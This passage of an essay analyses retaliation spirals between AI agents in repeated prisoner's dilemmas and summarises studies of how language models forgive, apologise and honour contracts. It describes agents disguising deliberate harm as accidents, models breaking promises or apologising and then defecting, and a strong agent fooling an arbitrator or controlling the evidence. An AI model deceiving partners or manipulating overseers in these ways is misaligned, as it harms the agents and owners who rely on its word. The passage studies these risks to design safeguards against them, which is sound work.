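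The American negotiators said both sides considered the December figures fair, but the two sides did not agree on what the money was for. When the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman announced the settlement, he again described the bombing as a serious violation of international law and asked for a thorough investigation, although the United States had already investigated.

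## How unequal standards of excuse lead to retaliation

China and the United States settled their claims over the embassy without agreeing on what had happened, but their diplomats had months to negotiate. Two agents on a shared server may deal with each other again within seconds. If they disagree about whether a lost job was an accident, each must decide how to treat the other before the dispute is settled.

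Game theorists study such choices with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each agent has a small job worth 30 in every round, and the job survives only if the other agent spends 20 protecting it. The table shows what each agent gains or loses compared with a round in which neither takes care.

| | Second agent takes care | Second agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent takes care** | Each gains 10 | First loses 20, second gains 30 |
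| **First agent does not** | First gains 30, second loses 20 | 0 each |

The first agent saves 20 by skipping care, whatever the second agent does. If both skip care for this reason, neither gains anything, although each would have gained 10 if both had taken care. When the agents interact repeatedly, they have a reason to take care, because each can respond to what the other did last time. The best-known way to respond is tit-for-tat, which means taking care in the first round and then copying the other agent's previous move. An agent that skips care once against tit-for-tat saves 20 but loses its own job, worth 30, in the next round.

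### One mistake between two agents

Tit-for-tat works badly when agents make mistakes. Suppose the weak agent tries to protect the strong agent's job in round one but overlooks a danger and destroys it. The strong agent sees only the loss, so it withholds care in round two, and the weak agent loses its own job. The weak agent took care in round two because the strong agent had done so in round one. In round three the weak agent withholds care, while the strong agent takes care because the weak agent did in round two. From then on they take turns harming each other, and each gains an average of 5 per round instead of 10.

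A second accident can make things worse if the agent whose turn it is to take care causes it. Both agents have then just done harm, so both withhold care in every later round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) calls this kind of mutual harm a "death spiral".

### When the agents use different standards

An agent playing tit-for-tat could avoid retaliation by ignoring losses it regards as accidents, but only if the other agent regards the same losses as accidents.

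Two agents can end up retaliating against each other even when each follows tit-for-tat correctly by its own standard. Suppose the strong agent judges the weak one by its own foresight. It would have noticed the danger, so it counts the lost job as negligence and withholds care once as punishment. The weak agent could not have noticed the danger and sees no fault in itself. It thinks the strong agent deliberately let a job fail for no reason, so it retaliates. The strong agent, which thought the matter was closed, sees the retaliation as a second offense, this time a deliberate one.

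| Strong agent's verdict on the loss | Weak agent's verdict on itself | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Accident | No retaliation |
| Negligence | Negligence | One punishment, which the weak agent accepts |
| Negligence | Accident | A punishment, then retaliation by each in turn |

Whenever one agent withholds care, the pair gains 10 in that round instead of 20. A harsh standard that both accept therefore costs them 10 per accident, for the single round of punishment. If their standards differ, an accident in the first of 20 rounds costs them 10 in each of the other 19, or 190. The difference between the standards does far more damage than the harshness of either. (The same thing can happen in the other direction if the strong agent has a genuine accident and the weak one doubts that such a capable agent could have.)

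If the weak agent has a 5% chance of an accident in each round, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through 20 rounds without one. A strong agent that excuses nothing therefore has a 64% chance of starting to retaliate within 20 rounds. If the strong agent excuses four accidents in five, the chance that an accident leads to retaliation in any given round is 1%, and the chance that retaliation starts within 20 rounds falls to 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

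This leniency hurts the strong agent if it cannot tell accidents from deliberate harm, because it will also excuse four in five deliberate harms. An agent that skips care on purpose and calls the result an accident saves 20. It then has a one-in-five chance of losing 30 in the next round, an average loss of 6, so it gains 14 on average.

| Share of harms the victim excuses | Chance of retaliation within 20 rounds | Average gain from one disguised harm |
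|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | −10 |
| One in three | 49% | 0 |
| Four in five | 18% | 14 |

The victim can excuse up to a third of harms before disguised harm becomes profitable, but excusing that many does little to prevent retaliation. It could excuse more if cooperation were worth more. For example, if each job were worth 80, the victim could excuse three-quarters of harms, which would lower the chance of retaliation to 22%.

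Counting harms helps the victim a little. An agent with a 5% accident rate has four or more accidents in 20 rounds less than 2% of the time, so a victim could reasonably stop excusing harms at the fourth. But an agent that added deliberate harms to its accidents, doubling its total rate of harm to 10%, would reach four only 13% of the time.

### Generous and contrite tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat excuses a fixed share of harms at random, regardless of who was at fault. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's version, the share is 10%. Generosity shortens feuds. If both agents excuse 10% of harms, an accident leads to nine retaliations on average before one agent excuses a harm. If they excuse a third, the average is two.

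Under contrite tit-for-tat, an agent that harms another by mistake accepts one retaliation and continues to take care, so the conflict ends there. The harmed agent still responds to every harm, so agents don't benefit from disguising deliberate harm as a mistake.

Contrition fails when the agents' standards differ, though it looks better than generosity, because the weak agent believes it did nothing wrong and so has nothing to be contrite about. It works between such agents only if each accepts retaliation for every harm it causes, whether or not it was at fault, which amounts to a small-scale version of strict liability. This would be a modest burden for the weak agent, since a 5% chance of losing 30 is an average loss of 1.5 per round, out of a gain of 10. The weak agent would also have to know that it had done harm. An agent that never learns that it destroyed a job will mistake the retaliation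 for an attack.

### People who could see one another's intentions

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested whether people excuse accidents they can recognize as accidents. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer switched one move in eight to its opposite. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another with the same partner. Some participants saw only their partner's resulting move, while others also saw the move their partner had chosen. The benefit of cooperating was 1.5 times its cost in one version, as in the server example, and four times its cost in the other. The table shows how often people cooperated in the last four games of each session.

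| Benefit of cooperation | Only results visible | Choices also visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times its cost | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times its cost | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When participants could see their partner's intentions, they cooperated roughly as much as people did without errors. When a partner's choice and the result differed, participants responded to the choice 82% of the time. But in the version with the lower benefit, about 15% used a strategy of holding known accidents against their partner. Rand and colleagues suggest that these people may have disliked earning less than their partner, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and strike first.

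The experiment supports making intentions visible, but it leaves out the hardest part of the server dispute, which is whether a more careful agent would have avoided the accident. In the experiment, the computer caused every accident and confirmed that it was one, so nobody could claim that a player had been careless.

Agents usually have to rely on each other's word. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) reports a later experiment in which players of a similar game could announce what they intended to do. Most messages were honest, though most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns from cooperating were high and reduced it when they were low. A weak agent's assurance that it meant no harm may therefore help least when the two agents have little to gain from cooperating.

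### Forgiveness between language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for 1,000-round games, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. In some games, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite by error. Players scored 3 points per round when both cooperated and 1 when both defected. Under the basic prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies scored 2.99 against one another without errors but only 2.07 with them, because they spent about half their rounds in mutual defection. When the prompt described a real-world situation instead of a game, errors lowered their score only from 2.64 to 2.51.

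In simulations by Willis and colleagues, errors also generally made an aggressive outcome more likely. Each population had 12 players, and successful strategies replaced unsuccessful ones until a single attitude remained. For one set of Claude's strategies, starting from equal numbers of each attitude, errors raised the frequency of an aggressive outcome from 16% to 37%. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors can mask aggression, because a victim cannot be sure that a defection was intended. The disguised harm on the server posed the same problem.

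In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the noise came from a player that moved at random, and the models always made the moves they chose. When the researchers kept returning the random player to the population, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini became more forgiving. The rate at which they cooperated after a partner had exploited them rose from 3.4% to 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to 23.4% for GPT-4o-mini. These two models and Claude 3 Haiku differed widely in how readily they forgave in a separate tournament, where they played each other, a Bayesian program and the random player.

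*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how often 25 models cooperated after an opponent's defection and found much lower rates in some newer models. The last column below applies each model's rate to a partner with a 5% chance of an accident per round.

| Model | Cooperates after a defection | Implied chance of retaliation within 20 rounds |
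|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.3% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.3% | 64% |

These rates are only rough guides. The first three, from Payne and Alloui-Cros, cover only rounds in which the model itself had cooperated, while Affonso's cover all rounds after a defection. The defections in both studies were also deliberate, and a model might forgive more if it had reason to suspect an accident.

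A concession can end retaliation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two Gemini Pro agents acted as competing producers. For every unit it made, each agent earned 15 minus their combined output. Both gradually cut their output from 5 to 3.75, the level that gave them the highest joint profit. The researchers then overrode one agent and raised its output to 5.625, and the other retaliated by going back up to 5. When the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

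The concession was large. The victim had lost about 7 from the betrayal. If it was still producing 5 when the concession came, it earned about 9 more in that round than under normal cooperation, so the result doesn't show that a smaller one would have been enough. Instructions may also have contributed, since in a companion game the researchers told agents to match cooperative moves and punish exploitation. When Yao and colleagues gave one producer a much higher valuation than the other, cooperation broke down abruptly.

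None of these experiments tested the dispute between the strong and the weak agent, or gave two agents different standards for excusing an accident. Some paired models of different ability, including Affonso's, in which 16 mostly cheaper models all played one another, but those games had no accidents. The closest is probably *When Agents Lie* (2026), in which different models interpreted the same public announcements differently. In one comparison, a Llama agent among Claude agents earned 0.02 while the Claude majority earned 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. The differences were small in other games.

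### What each remedy needs

A standard agreed in advance needs terms that both agents read the same way and a way to enforce them. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this with a strong model, GPT-4.1, and a weaker one, Qwen-3-30B. The two had to cross a board of colored squares, and each needed chips that only the other had. When GPT-4.1 moved first and they had only promises to rely on, GPT-4.1 scored 0 and Qwen-3-30B scored 8, partly because Qwen-3-30B broke all 31 of its promises. With a contract that transferred the chips automatically, they scored 54 and 47. When a judge model had to interpret their ordinary-language negotiations instead, they scored 23 and 20.

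Precise terms seem to help unequal agents a lot, provided that something enforces them. But the contracts didn't cover accidents, and agents can't list every danger beforehand. They would do better to agree on simple rules of conduct, such as listing the running jobs.

**Compensation without admission of fault** works only if both sides can measure the loss and the agent or its deployer can pay. The embassy payments were an example, since each government could describe the money as it liked. If the weak agent pays 30 for every job it destroys, the strong agent loses nothing and has no reason to retaliate. Compensation also avoids the main drawback of generosity, because disguised harm is no longer profitable when an agent that skips care to save 20 must pay 30.

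Whether AI agents would accept such payments seems to depend on the model. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of identical models how a previous round had gone and let them apologize, with or without taking on part of the other's penalty. After one agent had defected against a cooperating partner, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. Apologies were a poor guide to behavior. Mistral Large 3 apologized after its partner had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. Automatic payment would be safer than leaving the response to each model.

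Shared logs must be complete and understandable to both agents. If a log lets the victim judge correctly nine times in ten whether a harm was accidental, the chance of retaliation over an accident within 20 rounds falls to 10%, and an agent that disguises a harm as an accident loses 7 on average. Forgiving harms at random cannot both keep retaliation that rare and make disguised harm unprofitable. But a log can settle only what happened and what each agent knew, not whose foresight should be used to judge the harm.

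**A neutral arbitrator** can settle that question for them. It needs independent access to the evidence, and both agents must agree beforehand to accept its rulings. Even a wrong ruling can stop a feud, because the losing agent will expect the penalty and not mistake it for an attack. In Wyse and colleagues' experiment, the judge model made 3 mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved under the ordinary-language contracts. That is encouraging for simple questions, but deciding whether an agreement covers a square is much easier than deciding what an agent should have foreseen.

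### When the stronger agent argues better or controls the evidence

A strong agent may be able to talk an arbitrator into excusing it. If it is excused in 40% of the cases where it skipped care on purpose, it saves 20 each time and loses 30 in the other 60%, for an average gain of 2. The agent therefore has a reason to do harm if it can fool the arbitrator more than a third of the time. The arbitrator is harder to fool if it rules only on narrow facts, such as whether the agent listed the running jobs.

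Agreeing on a standard beforehand prevents arguments over each accident, but the stronger side may get its way in the negotiation. Wyse and colleagues observed this on boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help. When the players negotiated over points, the player in the better position gained a net 7.4 points on average from take-it-or-leave-it offers. Both players were the same model, so the advantage came from position rather than skill in argument. A strong agent that others depend on could have both advantages.

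More openness can make the bargain worse for the weaker side. In tests with GPT-4.1, the better-placed player gained a net 12.9 points when both players could see each other's positions and resources, and 5.1 when they could not. Logs shared after an accident should therefore cover the accident and little else.

| Remedy | If the strong agent argues better | If the strong agent controls the evidence |
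|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Works if the terms are simple and fair | Fails unless others can check compliance |
| Compensation | Works if the price is fixed beforehand | Works only if the victim can show the loss and who caused it |
| Shared logs | The facts hold, but their meaning is open to argument | Fails unless someone else keeps the logs |
| Arbitrator | Works best on narrow factual questions | Fails without independent access |

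Control of the evidence is the more serious problem, since it can defeat all four remedies. The server's owner could solve much of it by recording every restart and every lost job in a log that neither agent can alter. A fixed payment for each lost job would then require no argument about foresight. The weak agent's deployer would still pay for accidents that the agent could not have avoided, and might fairly ask the strong agent to share the cost if the strong agent had seen the danger and given no warning.
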